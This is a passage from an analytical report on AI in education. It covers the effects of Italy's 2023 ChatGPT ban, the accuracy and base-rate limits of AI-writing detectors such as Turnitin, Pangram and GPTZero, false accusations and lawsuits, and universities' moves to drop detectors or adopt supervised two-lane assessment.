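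GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool, was also available. Bonabi and colleagues found that output fell by 5.2 per cent in projects written in languages Copilot fully supported and by 8.5 per cent in other projects. They call these effects similar. The gap is too small to be statistically convincing, but output fell less where Copilot was fully supported, as one would expect if some people had switched to it.

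If many people got around the ban, 6.4 per cent understates how much ChatGPT helped programmers. It may still be a fair estimate of how much the ban hurt them, because a regulator who blocks a website has to expect some people to get around the block.

### Did privacy improve?

Italy blocked ChatGPT to protect personal data, but all three papers measure a side effect, and none examines whether people's data became safer.

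The ban itself may have done little. OpenAI had already fixed the bug behind the leak, and blocking the website did not remove anyone's data from already-trained models. Italians who stopped using ChatGPT gave the company less new information for four weeks, but others kept using it through VPNs. Some free VPN services also collect their users' data, so part of the risk may have moved to companies that the authority wasn't watching.

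The better argument for the ban is that it gave the authority leverage. In April the authority published a list of demands, most due by the end of the month. Before Italians regained access, OpenAI published a notice explaining which personal data it used for training and gave people in Europe a form to object to that use. It also let people request the deletion of false information about themselves, saying it could not yet correct such errors. Existing Italian users had to confirm that they were adults, or at least 13 with a parent's consent, and new users had to enter their date of birth.

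Some of these changes were weak, such as the age check, which a ten-year-old can pass by typing in a false birthday. OpenAI might have made some of them anyway, since other European regulators had begun to look into ChatGPT that spring. But it made them within a month, and a request without a ban would probably have taken longer. People outside Italy could use the objection form too. Judging the changes fairly would require knowing how many people used the form, whether OpenAI honoured their objections, and how many children the age check kept out.

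The ban reduced Italian programmers' public output by a few per cent for a month. Bonabi and colleagues found that overall output returned to normal after the ban, although there are signs that novices had not fully recovered four weeks later. That loss seems tolerable if the changes to ChatGPT did some good. It would be harder to defend if a ban had no clear demands or end date.

A short school ban can give officials time in the same way. Banks used the months after New York's first block to talk to technology companies and to teachers who already used AI. Kelly Gonez, who chairs the Los Angeles school board's AI committee, told LAist that she didn't expect the pause to last forever but that it gave the district a chance to think through its policy.

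School districts have less leverage than a national regulator over the chatbots on students' phones, but they have plenty over companies that sell them software. New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, says companies whose products fall short of the city's standards can still work with the city to meet them. A company that wants to keep its largest school customer has a good reason to add a way to turn AI off.

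## How accurate are AI-writing detectors?

An AI-writing detector examines the finished essay, so unlike a block on a school network, it can be used no matter where the student wrote it. Detectors made so many mistakes in 2023 that the whole technology got a bad reputation. The best ones now rarely mistake purely human writing for AI writing. They are much less useful when a student writes a draft and has AI polish it, and even a very accurate detector can leave a teacher unsure about a particular essay.

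### How detectors work

A language model writes by repeatedly picking a likely next word. Some detectors exploit this by running a text through a language model and measuring how well the model could have predicted it. The usual measure is perplexity. If the model gives the words of a text the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

A text has a perplexity of 20 if a language model gives every word a one-in-twenty chance. AI text tends to score low because people choose unexpected words more often than models do. A detector may also measure burstiness, which is how much the predictability of the words varies across the text. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tested three commercial detectors in 2026, GPTZero relies on both measures.

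Detectors that look for predictable text can misjudge human writing, because people can write predictably too. OpenAI's extreme example is a list of the first 1,000 prime numbers, which is the same whoever writes it.

Other detectors are classifiers. Their developers collect human and AI texts, ideally on the same topics, and train a neural network to tell them apart. Pangram and Originality.ai work this way, and so did a detector that OpenAI released in 2023. A classifier can pick up patterns that nobody thought to measure, but it can also learn an accidental difference between the two collections. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) warns that such a detector is sometimes extremely confident in a wrong answer when a text is unlike those it was trained on.

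Many universities already had Turnitin's plagiarism checker. Its AI detector divides an essay into overlapping segments, scores each one and shows the teacher the average, according to UW-Superior's *Canvas* guide. A score of 40 per cent could therefore mean that a few passages looked very much like AI, or that the whole essay looked slightly like it. The score is not the probability that the student cheated, and the software has no information about what the teacher allowed or whose ideas are in the essay.

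A plagiarism report identifies the source a student may have copied, so anyone can compare the two texts. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out that AI detectors cannot provide this kind of evidence. A student who disputes the result has only a number to examine.

### Missed AI text and false accusations

To turn a score into a verdict, somebody has to choose a threshold. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, a University of Chicago working paper, define the two possible errors in terms of a score *s* and a threshold *τ*:

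false positive rate = P(*s* ≥ *τ* | a person wrote the text)

false negative rate = P(*s* < *τ* | AI wrote the text)

A higher threshold means fewer false accusations but more missed AI text. When Jabarian and Imas raised Pangram's threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, its false positive rate fell from 0.1 per cent to zero. The share of AI texts it missed rose from 0.5–1.4 per cent to 1.6–3.8 per cent, depending on which model had written them.

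Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution decide how many false accusations it can tolerate, then set the detector's threshold to stay under that limit. They recommend a strict limit for education. Turnitin has moved in this direction. Since July 2024 it has shown an asterisk instead of any score below 20 per cent, a change meant to avoid false positives, according to the University of Melbourne's *Turnitin* guide. As a result, an essay with a few AI-written paragraphs may get no visible flag.

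### Why the share of AI essays matters

Suppose a university runs 10,000 essays through a detector that catches 90 per cent of the AI-written ones. How far a teacher can trust a flag depends on the detector's false positive rate and on the base rate, the share of essays that AI wrote.

| Essays written by AI | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Chance that a flagged essay is AI-written |
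|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (20%) | 1% | 1,800 | 80 | 96% |
| 100 (1%) | 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 2,000 (20%) | 4% | 1,800 | 320 | 85% |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule. With a base rate *b*, a detection rate *d* and a false positive rate *f*,

P(AI | flag) = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The detector is equally good in the first two rows. But where few students use AI, so many essays are written without it that even a 1 per cent error rate produces more wrong flags than right ones.

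The 4 per cent rate in the last row comes from Turnitin's figure for single sentences. In *Understanding the false positive rate for sentences of our AI writing detection*, Annie Chechitelli, Turnitin's chief product officer, gives a false positive rate of about 4 per cent for sentences and less than 1 per cent for documents, so the higher figure does not mean that Turnitin flags the essays of 4 per cent of honest students. A 4 per cent rate for whole texts is still realistic for some products. Originality.ai wrongly flagged 19 of the 495 human passages in Epoch AI's test.

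Mount Royal University's *Advisory* (2026), which recommends that its teachers avoid detectors, cites a paper by Bassett and colleagues that uses the same figures of 90 and 1 per cent. The advisory argues that because a university doesn't know how many students use AI, it cannot tell whether a flag is almost certainly right or more likely to be wrong than right.

That goes a little too far, because the university knows how many essays the detector flagged. Wrong flags can't make up more than *f* of all essays, so the share of flags that are wrong is at most *f* divided by the share of essays flagged. In the first row, the detector flags 18.8 per cent of essays, so at most about 5 per cent of its flags are wrong. In the second, it flags only 1.89 per cent, so more than half of its flags could be wrong. It is harder for a university to find out *f* for its own students.

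### The early record

OpenAI released its detector in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT. On a set of test texts, it caught 26 per cent of the AI writing and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of the human writing. If AI had written 20 per cent of the 10,000 essays above, the detector would have caught 520 of them and wrongly flagged 720 human essays. OpenAI told people not to base decisions mainly on it, and withdrew it that July because it was too inaccurate.

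The best-known evidence against detectors comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023), which tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for foreign students, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61 per cent of the TOEFL essays and about 5 per cent of the American ones as AI-written. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 18 were flagged by all seven detectors and 89 by at least one.

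Liang and colleagues attributed the false flags to perplexity, a measure of how hard a text's words are to predict. People writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, which lowers it. To test this explanation, the researchers had ChatGPT simplify the vocabulary of the American essays, and the share flagged rose to 57 per cent. The flags weren't entirely wrong, since AI had edited those essays, but perplexity had fallen as the explanation predicts.

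The study was small, as its authors acknowledged. The TOEFL essays all came from one Chinese education forum, and the two groups of writers differed in age and essay topic as well as first language. Most of the detectors also relied on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. But a gap of 61 percent to 5 percent is too big to dismiss on those grounds, and universities that bought a detector in 2023 had good reason to worry.

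Larger comparisons from that time were also discouraging. Mount Royal University cites one by Weber-Wulff and colleagues in which all 14 tools, including Turnitin, were right less than 80 per cent of the time. In another, by Walters, the false positive rates of 16 tools ranged from zero to 31 per cent.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The leading commercial detectors have done much better in newer tests. Jabarian and Imas used 1,992 passages that people wrote before 2020, including news articles, blog posts, product reviews, CVs and extracts from novels, and had four language models each write a counterpart to every passage. Epoch AI used 495 passages of about 500 words, written before 2022 by well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists.

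*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) examined abstracts of academic papers, including 306 from 2013 to 2015. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) used 150 human-written magazine and newspaper articles and 150 AI-generated versions with the same headlines.

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) provides the evidence closest to student work. It covers nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme over six admissions cycles, each application with at least five essays. The first three cycles came before ChatGPT could have had much influence, so any essay flagged as AI-written from those years is almost certainly a false positive.

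| Test | Human-written texts | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 passages of six kinds | 0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Russell and colleagues | 150 articles | 2% | 0.7% | Not tested |
| Isley and colleagues | Admissions essays, 2020–2022 | 0–0.1% | 0.1–0.3% | Not tested |
| Karr and colleagues | 306 abstracts, 2013–2015 | 0% | 0% | Not tested |
| Epoch AI | 495 passages by published writers | 0% | 0% | 4% |

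The percentages are false positive rates. Jabarian and Imas also tested RoBERTa, a free open-source detector, which wrongly flagged 95 per cent of the human passages at the same threshold of 0.5. A university told that AI detectors are accurate, or useless, should therefore ask which detector the claim is about.

A detector that makes no mistakes on *n* independent texts could still have a true error rate as high as about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. For Epoch AI's 495 passages, that limit is 0.6 per cent, or 60 wrong flags among 10,000 honest essays. The real uncertainty is larger because Epoch AI took five passages from each writer, so the passages aren't independent. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports perfect scores for Pangram and GPTZero on only 200 human texts, so their true error rates could be as high as about 1.5 per cent.

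In Epoch AI's test, the three detectors also caught nearly all AI text that came from a simple request, each missing at most 2 of 297 passages. They missed between 10 and 18 per cent of a harder set, and about a quarter or more of its scientific passages. Rewriting AI text generally makes detectors less likely to catch it. Results can also depend on which model wrote the text. At a threshold of 0.5 in Jabarian and Imas's test, Originality.ai missed 3 per cent of Gemini 2.0 Flash's passages and 37 per cent of Claude Opus 4's.

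Isley and colleagues' figures also suggest that a base rate of 1 per cent is now too low in some settings. In 2025 GPTZero classified 29 per cent of the essays as AI-written with high confidence, although the programme prohibited AI. If its false positive rate was still no higher than 0.3 per cent, no more than about one flag in a hundred was wrong.

None of the five tests included Turnitin. The company checked its detector on 800,000 papers from before ChatGPT and again found a false positive rate below 1 per cent for documents it scored above 20 per cent, according to Campus Technology's *Turnitin* (2023). The sample was large, but the test was not independent. Mount Royal University cites a 2024 study by Perkins and colleagues in which Turnitin correctly identified only half of the unedited AI texts. Turnitin may well have improved since then, as its competitors have, but their results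 can't show whether it has.

### Can people do better?

Some people can recognise AI writing, though probably not most teachers. Russell and colleagues hired five freelancers who often used AI for writing work, and their majority vote was wrong on one of 300 articles. Four people with little such experience did barely better than chance on the first 60 articles. They recognised 57 per cent of the AI articles but also labelled about half of the human-written ones as AI. They were nearly as confident as the experienced group, with an average confidence rating of 4 out of 5.

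The experts were less reliable individually than as a group. One wrongly flagged 12 per cent of the human articles, and another missed 41 per cent of the AI ones. A university copying the method would need several skilled readers for each suspicious essay, which might be affordable for an appeal but not for routine marking.

Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge 100 essays and compared their answers with GPTZero's. Given one human-written essay and one AI-written essay, the officers would have rated the AI essay as more suspicious about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, so a teacher's suspicion is only weak evidence that a student used AI.

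### Non-native writers today

Critics still cite the 61 per cent figure from 2023 as if it described current products. Both Mount Royal University and Aformeziem, in *Catching the wrong students*, a 2026 blog post for the Higher Education Policy Institute in Britain, do this. But Isley and colleagues looked for the same bias in the essays from before ChatGPT and found no evidence that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants more often than domestic ones. It also flagged people who had submitted a TOEFL or IELTS score no more often than those who had not.

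This is good evidence that the large gap of 2023 has gone, at least for GPTZero and people with fairly good English, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. The detector wrongly flagged only 0.8 per cent of the applicants from those years, so there were probably only about 30 false positives to compare. Applicants to a competitive master's programme also write better English than many first-year students, and may have had help with their essays.

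According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, Turnitin says it found a significant difference between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words. No independent test in this group has checked that claim.

Many free detectors still mistake non-native writers' work for AI writing. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 of them on 135,389 manuscripts that non-native writers had sent to an editing company. On the manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the false positive rates ranged from zero to 100 per cent. The four detectors that relied on simple statistics about word predictability flagged almost everything.

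Park and colleagues also tested versions of the manuscripts that human editors had corrected. Editing lowered one detector's false-positive rate from 17 to 8 per cent but raised another's from 25 to 32 per cent. The style of the English clearly affects these detectors, but they don't always flag clumsy writing more often. The study has no comparison group of native writers, so it doesn't show that the detectors wrongly flag non-native writers more often than others.

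### Text that is partly AI

Many students now write their own drafts and ask a chatbot to improve them. Karr and colleagues imitated this by having Google's Gemini improve the prose of their abstracts. Pangram flagged 64 per cent of the rewritten abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and 80 per cent of those from 2023 to 2025. GPTZero flagged 38 and 49 per cent respectively.

They describe this as a risk of punishing honest writers. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tested Pangram on abstracts that AI had rewritten and raised the opposite concern, that AI-written text would go undetected. Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts, but it labelled 27 to 45 per cent of the rewritten ones as fully human, depending on the field. It flagged the other 55 to 73 per cent, not far from what Karr and colleagues found.

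The two papers agree fairly well about what Pangram does but disagree about which result is the mistake. Flagging an AI-polished essay is wrong if the course allows AI editing, and failing to flag it is wrong if the course forbids it. Better software can't resolve this disagreement, and a student who doesn't know the course's rule can't either. Jabarian and Imas note that permitted uses, such as correcting grammar, may be hard to distinguish from other uses.

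Pangram and GPTZero offer a "mixed" label for texts written partly by AI, but this label is less reliable. When Isley and colleagues counted mixed labels as flags, Pangram's false positive rate on essays from before ChatGPT rose from at most 0.1 per cent to between 1.4 and 2.8 per cent.

Recent texts are difficult to use for testing detectors because nobody knows whether their authors used AI. In Karr and colleagues' sample, Pangram flagged 27 per cent of the unaltered theology abstracts from 2023 to 2025, but only 2 per cent of the chemistry abstracts. Karr and colleagues take this as a sign that detectors treat disciplines unevenly. But Pangram flagged none of the 74 theology abstracts from ten years earlier, so it seems at least as likely that the recent theologians had used AI more often than the chemists.

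### Why a good average doesn't settle one case

A detector can have a low average false positive rate and still work badly for one group of people. Imagine a detector that never flags honest essays by 95 per cent of students but flags 20 per cent of honest essays by the other 5 per cent, whose natural style resembles AI's. Its overall false positive rate is 1 per cent, as in the worked example. With a base rate of 20 per cent, a flag is always right for students in the large group but has only a 53 per cent chance of being right for those in the small group. The teacher doesn't know which group a flagged student belongs to.

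Autistic students may be such a group, though the evidence so far is anecdotal. Aformeziem describes an autistic student in England whose university accused them over a flagged essay and later withdrew the finding. The same software had wrongly flagged an earlier piece of the student's work. If a detector tends to flag a person's writing style, a second flag adds little evidence that the person used AI.

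Students also submit many essays, which raises their chance of being wrongly flagged at least once. If errors were independent, an honest student who submits 40 essays would have a 33 per cent chance of at least one wrong flag at a 1 per cent false positive rate, and a 4 per cent chance at a 0.1 per cent rate. The same effect appears in the admissions data, where GPTZero wrongly flagged at most 0.3 per cent of essays in any year before ChatGPT but up to 1.4 per cent of applicants.

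A second detector can help only if it makes different mistakes from the first. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) tested GPTZero on 1,000 articles that Pangram had already labelled, half as AI and half as human. The two detectors disagreed on 118 articles. Pangram had labelled 108 of those as AI, and GPTZero did not. Requiring both to agree would protect some honest writers but miss more AI text, and someone would still have to judge the articles on which they disagree.

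Evidence that doesn't depend on the essay's style would help most, such as earlier drafts, the document's editing history or a conversation in which the student explains the argument. A detector's flag can be a reason to ask for these. Turnitin's documentation, as Mount Royal University quotes it, states that the detector should not be "the sole basis for adverse actions against a student".

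## What happened at universities that bought detectors?

In early April 2023, Turnitin switched on an AI-writing detector for customers of its plagiarism checker, so many universities got a detector without seeking one out. Turnitin gave them less than a day's notice and no way to turn it off, according to Vanderbilt University's *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We're Disabling Turnitin's AI Detector* (2023). Colorado State and some partner universities asked Turnitin to leave them out. Colorado State University's *Why you can't find Turnitin's AI Writing Detection tool* explains that teachers could not see how the detector reached its scores, and that the university wanted time to prepare its staff.

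### What the detector cost

Turnitin's AI detector was free until June 2024, when the company made it a paid extra. San Francisco State then dropped it, as Alvarado (2024) announced in *Discontinuation of TurnItIn AI detection tool availability*. There was demand elsewhere in the California State University system, but only six campuses bought the detector at the first price. Turnitin then offered a discount if the system bought it for everyone, and the chancellor's office paid about $100,200 to give it to 16 more campuses. The Markup's *Turnitin charged colleges vastly different amounts to detect plagarism* (2025) puts the final price at $3.12 per student, compared with $2.71 for the plagiarism checker alone.

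In 2025 the Cal State system paid an extra $163,000 for Turnitin's AI detector, roughly 15 per cent of its Turnitin bill, according to The Markup's *California colleges spend millions to catch plagiarism and AI* (2025). That is about 41 cents per student. Teachers hoped the detector would discourage students from using ChatGPT and identify those who did.

By default, Turnitin scans every assignment, including those that nobody finds suspicious. That probably lowers the share of scanned assignments that are AI-written and so makes a larger share of the flags wrong.

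### Asking ChatGPT whether it wrote an essay

The most widely reported false accusations of that spring came from an instructor who used ChatGPT instead of a detector. On 15 May 2023 the instructor, at Texas A&M University–Commerce, emailed his final-year animal science students to say that he had pasted their assignments into ChatGPT and intended to give zeros or temporary incompletes where its response was that the text was AI-generated, according to the AI Incident Database's *Jared Mumm*. ChatGPT cannot reliably identify AI-generated text. Steven Schwartz had made the same mistake in *Mata* when he asked ChatGPT whether an invented case was real.

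Two days later, Texas A&M University-Commerce announced that nobody would fail, according to the local radio station KETR (2023). The university said in its own statement that it had cleared several students, that one had admitted using ChatGPT in the course, and that several others had chosen to write a new assignment.

The university also said it was working to adopt AI detection tools. Almost any commercial detector would have been better than asking ChatGPT. But the instructor also treated a machine's answer as proof, and a teacher can do that just as easily with Turnitin.

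### What became of the accusations

Several universities, including Washington State University, turned Turnitin's warning against relying on a score alone into a rule. Even so, 33 per cent of Washington State's hearing-board cases about AI between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because a detector's result was the only evidence, according to *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software* by the university's vice provost (Davis, 2026).

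Instructors thus kept bringing cases that the university's own policy ruled out. The board found only that nobody had produced enough evidence against a third of the accused students, not that they were innocent. It protected those students from a penalty, but they still went through months of worry and had to prepare a defence.

Davis also estimated that Turnitin had wrongly flagged almost 1,485 of the 148,547 assignments it analysed in autumn 2024. The estimate applies a 1 per cent error rate to every assignment, including any that AI wrote.

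Australian Catholic University (ACU) had a similar policy. In its staff guidance, *Turnitin AI writing detection tool* (2023), it told teachers not to use the score as the only evidence for an allegation. *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) reports that ACU registered nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90 per cent of them related to AI, according to internal documents seen by the Australian broadcaster ABC. Bergin also found emails and documents indicating that ACU regularly relied on Turnitin's report alone.

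Tania Broadley, ACU's deputy vice-chancellor, told Bergin that the figures were "substantially overstated". She said investigators had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals, and that they immediately dismissed any case where Turnitin's detector was the only evidence. About half of the confirmed breaches involved AI.

Some later accounts misreported these numbers. The Daily Perspective's *How Australian Universities' War on AI Cheating Became War on Trust* (2026) described all 6,000 referrals as false accusations and the 90 per cent as the share of cases that collapsed. ACU has not disclosed how many students it wrongly accused.

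The ABC's figures and Broadley's are also hard to reconcile. If 90 per cent of referrals concerned AI, at most 10 per cent of referrals could have led to confirmed breaches of other kinds. AI made up only about half of confirmed breaches, so all confirmed breaches together could make up at most about 20 per cent of referrals. Adding dismissals would still account for less than half of referrals. The rest may have ended in a milder outcome, such as a finding of "poor academic practice", which ACU uses for minor misconduct. Otherwise the 90 per cent figure is probably too high.

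An investigation can harm an innocent student even if it clears them. ACU took six months to clear a nursing student called Madeleine. During that time her transcript read "results withheld", which she believes is partly why no hospital offered her a graduate position.

### Students go to court

The *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026) from GradPilot, a company that sells help with essays, lists six American lawsuits, two of them against schools rather than universities. One student had won outright, schools or universities had won two cases, and three were pending. No court had ruled against the use of detectors as such.

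Orion Newby, the student who won, was a first-year at Adelphi University in New York State and belonged to its support programme for students with autism and related disorders. Turnitin rated his history essay 100 per cent AI-generated. Newby said that a tutor had helped him with grammar, and two other detectors classified the essay as human-written. The university's academic integrity officer ruled against him without considering those results. The same officer then rejected his appeal.

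In January 2026 a judge called the finding against Newby "without valid basis and devoid of reason" and ordered Adelphi to clear his record, according to LCW's *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record For Student* (2026). His penalty had been a compulsory plagiarism workshop. Few students could afford the six-figure sum that his mother told Newsday the family spent on legal costs. She said they spent it because a second offence could have led to expulsion.

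Haishan Yang, a doctoral student whom the University of Minnesota expelled over an exam, lost in both state and federal court. The hearing panel relied on the graders' ability to recognise AI writing rather than on a detector, and it also cited irrelevant sources, missing citations and Yang's inconsistent testimony. *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* (Brown, 2026) reports that the state appeals court found this evidence sufficient. Unlike Newby, Yang had received months of notice and a full hearing. These protections do not ensure that graders can recognise AI writing, however, and inexperienced readers in Russell and colleagues' test did barely better than chance.

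A teaching assistant at Yale flagged the exam of only one of 72 executive MBA students, Thierry Rignol. GPTZero rated several of his answers as probably AI-written, and one answer overlapped substantially with ChatGPT's answer to the same question. Yale repeatedly asked Rignol for his Microsoft Word file, but he didn't explain until the hearing that he had used Apple Pages. Yale suspended him for a year for "not being forthcoming" and later gave him an F. He sued in February 2025, and the case was still far from trial in August 2026, according to eDiscovery Today's *The Yale AI-Cheating Dispute That Turned into a Big Lawsuit* (2026).

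These cases give universities much more reason to hold fair hearings and consider all the evidence than to find out how often their detector is wrong.

### Universities switch the detector off

Turnitin's detector was a response to alarm about ChatGPT. Vanderbilt disabled it in August 2023, after four months, objecting that the company did not explain how it worked. The university also calculated that, with a 1 per cent error rate, the detector would have wrongly labelled about 750 of the 75,000 papers the university submitted in 2022. It also cited widely reported false accusations at other universities.

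Other universities followed, and some pointed to those that had gone first. Montclair State University's *Automatic Detection of AI Writing* mentions Vanderbilt and three other universities in explaining why Montclair State withdrew its detector that November. Davis wrote that the cancellation would align Washington State with six other research universities. This looks like the copying that DiMaggio and Powell described, although a university can also learn from a peer's bad experience.

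The University of Waterloo in Canada stopped using Turnitin's AI detector in September 2025. The university's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) cites research on unreliability and bias, the price in US dollars, and the university's own tests, in which the detector rated human writing as 100 per cent AI more than once. The University of Cape Town followed on 1 October. Its deputy vice-chancellor said that unreliable scores put student trust and academic fairness at risk (Nozulela, 2025, *UCT discontinues AI detection tools, including Turnitin's AI Score*).

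Curtin University in Western Australia disabled Turnitin's AI detector on 1 January 2026. Its *Update on Turnitin AI-Detection Tool* (2025) gives the reasons as "fostering trust and clarity" and making assessment more secure. Washington State University cancelled its detector in February 2026 because the detector produced false positives, accused students were distressed, and students could not see its report before their instructor did.

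Some of the research behind these decisions was out of date. But the newer independent tests did not include Turnitin, so a university that wanted to keep Turnitin's detector had little evidence to rely on except the company's own figures.

Other universities have left Turnitin for reasons unrelated to false accusations. The University of Southampton decided in August 2026 not to renew its contract because proposed terms would have let the company train AI services on students' work. Times Higher Education's *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students' work to train AI* (2026) reports that Turnitin postponed the change and denies using student work to train Clarity, its writing tool. California Polytechnic State University in San Luis Obispo cancelled because too few teachers used the software to justify its cost. Neither decision should be counted as a rejection of AI detection.

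Switching a detector off prevents the false accusations that start with its score, but teachers can still accuse students on a hunch. ACU abandoned the detector in March 2025, and its students were still complaining online about AI accusations in September. A university would have to count wrongful accusations of both kinds before and after dropping the detector to find out whether doing so protects honest students.

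### The case for a first signal

Washington State's instructors learned of the cancellation mid-semester. One objection, posted in WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*, was that university policy already prohibited the misuse on which much of the decision was based. Some instructors had used the score properly, as a reason to compare an essay with a student's earlier work or look for firmer evidence. They found it particularly useful in online courses with a lot of writing. The post also included questions about how the university had measured students' distress and why it kept buying AI products while offering teachers so little help against their misuse.

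The instructors' argument is a good one, but a rule against relying on a score alone is easier to enforce at a hearing than in an office, and the 33 per cent figure suggests that many of their colleagues ignored the rule. The university could have kept the detector and refused any complaint that lacked evidence besides the score, which would have protected students from weak cases before they reached the hearing board.

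In *Why I'm still using AI detection after all, alongside many other strategies*, Mills describes how a writing teacher at a Californian community college changed her mind about detectors after arguing against them for two years. A student had kept submitting work that was clearly not his own, along with a document history that showed him typing it. He confessed only when he realised that an appeal would involve detection software.

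Mills now tells her students that she uses Turnitin partly as a deterrent. If it flags an essay, she talks to the student and gives the benefit of the doubt to anyone who can discuss the work and show how they wrote it. In autumn 2025 flags rose sharply, and many of these meetings ended with Mills apologising. In an anonymous survey at the end of the semester, none of her students opposed detection outright. Students may be more forgiving of a false flag when it leads to a conversation rather than a letter from the misconduct office.

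### Did detectors reduce cheating?

No study appears to have measured whether buying a detector makes students cheat less. Mills's story is about one student, who had already cheated in a class that discouraged it. Jesse Stommel, who teaches writing at the University of Denver, told The Markup that "deterrence doesn't actually work", but he was drawing on criminal justice and did not cite a test of detectors.

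Detectors have changed how students behave. The Markup interviewed more than a dozen Californian undergraduates, and nearly all had some strategy for avoiding a false accusation. One adds typos to her essays, and many run their work through a detector before they submit it. A student who has used AI can also check an essay with a detector and rewrite it until the score drops. Detectors may therefore deter careless cheating but encourage students to switch to methods that are harder to catch.

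Turnitin's data show that AI use is common at universities that run essays through its software. *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (Jha, 2026) reports that 53.6 per cent of Australian submissions between October 2025 and April 2026 involved some AI. Much of that use may have been allowed, and the figure might have been higher without detectors.

The Cal State purchase would make a reasonable natural experiment. Six campuses bought the detector first and 16 got it later, so a difference-in-differences study could compare the two groups during the months when only the first had it. The study couldn't use the detector's own flags as its outcome, because the second group had none in those months. But Turnitin keeps student papers, so researchers could run a different, well-tested detector on a sample from every campus, written before and after the first six bought theirs.

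The six universities that bought the detector early may have done so because they had more cheating, so the study would need to check that AI use had been rising at a similar rate in both groups before the purchases. It would also need an anonymous survey to detect AI use by students who had learned to disguise AI text.

### Who has to prove what

A student who cannot refute a bare detector score has to prove authorship some other way. ACU's officers asked for handwritten notes and internet search histories, a practice Broadley says has ended. One paramedic student handed over dozens of pages of evidence to contest a single Turnitin report. The University of Melbourne's student magazine, Farrago, reports that students there often have to supply drafts, notes and editing histories and explain their work in a meeting.

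In South Africa, an accused student paid $19 for GPTZero to try to clear her name. GPTZero and Turnitin flagged different passages, with some overlap, and each also flagged a different one of the professor's own questions. Daily Maverick's *Turning off AI detection software is the right call for SA universities* uses her case to argue against detectors. At the University at Buffalo, a master's student sent her professor her browser history and was under review for several weeks before the university cleared her, according to GovTech's *University at Buffalo Students Protest Use of AI Detection Tool*.

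The University of Western Australia's *New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct* describes a survey that compared 22 students under formal investigation with more than 1,000 others. The investigated group is tiny, and the survey covers misconduct in general, not just AI accusations. It also doesn't distinguish between the distress of innocent students and those who had cheated.

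Some universities now encourage students to collect evidence that they wrote their own work before anyone questions it. Curtin recommends Grammarly Authorship, which tracks the writing process, and planned to offer Turnitin Clarity from the second half of 2026. These tools give honest students better evidence than a second detector's score. But they extend surveillance from the finished essay to the writing process, and their records may not prove authorship. Mills's student also had a document history, but he may have retyped an AI essay by hand or used a program that imitates typing.

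Investigations also take a lot of staff time. ACU told one student that ten weeks was "well within the timeframe allowed", citing the number of referrals and a shortage of staff. Leah Kaufmann, an ACU academic and union official, said staff were struggling to keep up and the rules kept changing. A detector that costs 41 cents per student can therefore be expensive if staff have to follow up many flags.

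### Two lanes

The University of Sydney has tried to make detection unnecessary. Its "two-lane" model divides assessments into supervised ones that verify what students can do and others that help students learn, in which they may use AI. Danny Liu, who helped develop the model, told Bergin that it aims to verify whether students are learning rather than whether they are cheating. Curtin University has adopted the model, and its *GenAI Guidance for Curtin Educators in 2026* (2026) explains the difference.

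| | Lane 1 | Lane 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Verify learning | Support learning |
| Conditions | Supervised, in real time | Unsupervised, in the student's own time |
| Examples | Exams, oral assessments, placements | Essays, reports, portfolios |
| AI | Teachers can restrict or prohibit it | Teachers may permit it, and prohibiting it is "inadvisable" |

Under the guide, teachers should set only rules they can realistically enforce. The University of New England (UNE) in Australia reached the same conclusion. It allows unrestricted AI use in "learning tasks" and supervises "assurance tasks". UNE says it turned off Turnitin's detector in February 2026 because this approach made the detector unnecessary.

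Supervision makes the first lane secure. Rignol's four-hour exam at Yale banned AI and the internet, but students timed themselves and nobody was watching. Many Californian colleges processed more cheating cases when teaching moved online in 2020–21 and fewer, sometimes far fewer, once students returned to the classroom, which is some indirect evidence that supervision matters. These figures count accusations rather than acts of cheating, and colleges were buying more detection software at the time, so part of the rise may reflect closer checking.

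There is less evidence for the two-lane model itself. The University of Sydney was only finishing its first semester under the new framework in late 2025, according to its *False flags and broken trust* (2025). By February 2026 Davis was already recommending the model to instructors at Washington State. Its logic is sound, because a supervised student without a device can't easily consult a chatbot. But that doesn't show whether students learn as much, or more, from essays that AI may help write. A university could study this by comparing students' results in the supervised lane before and after the change.

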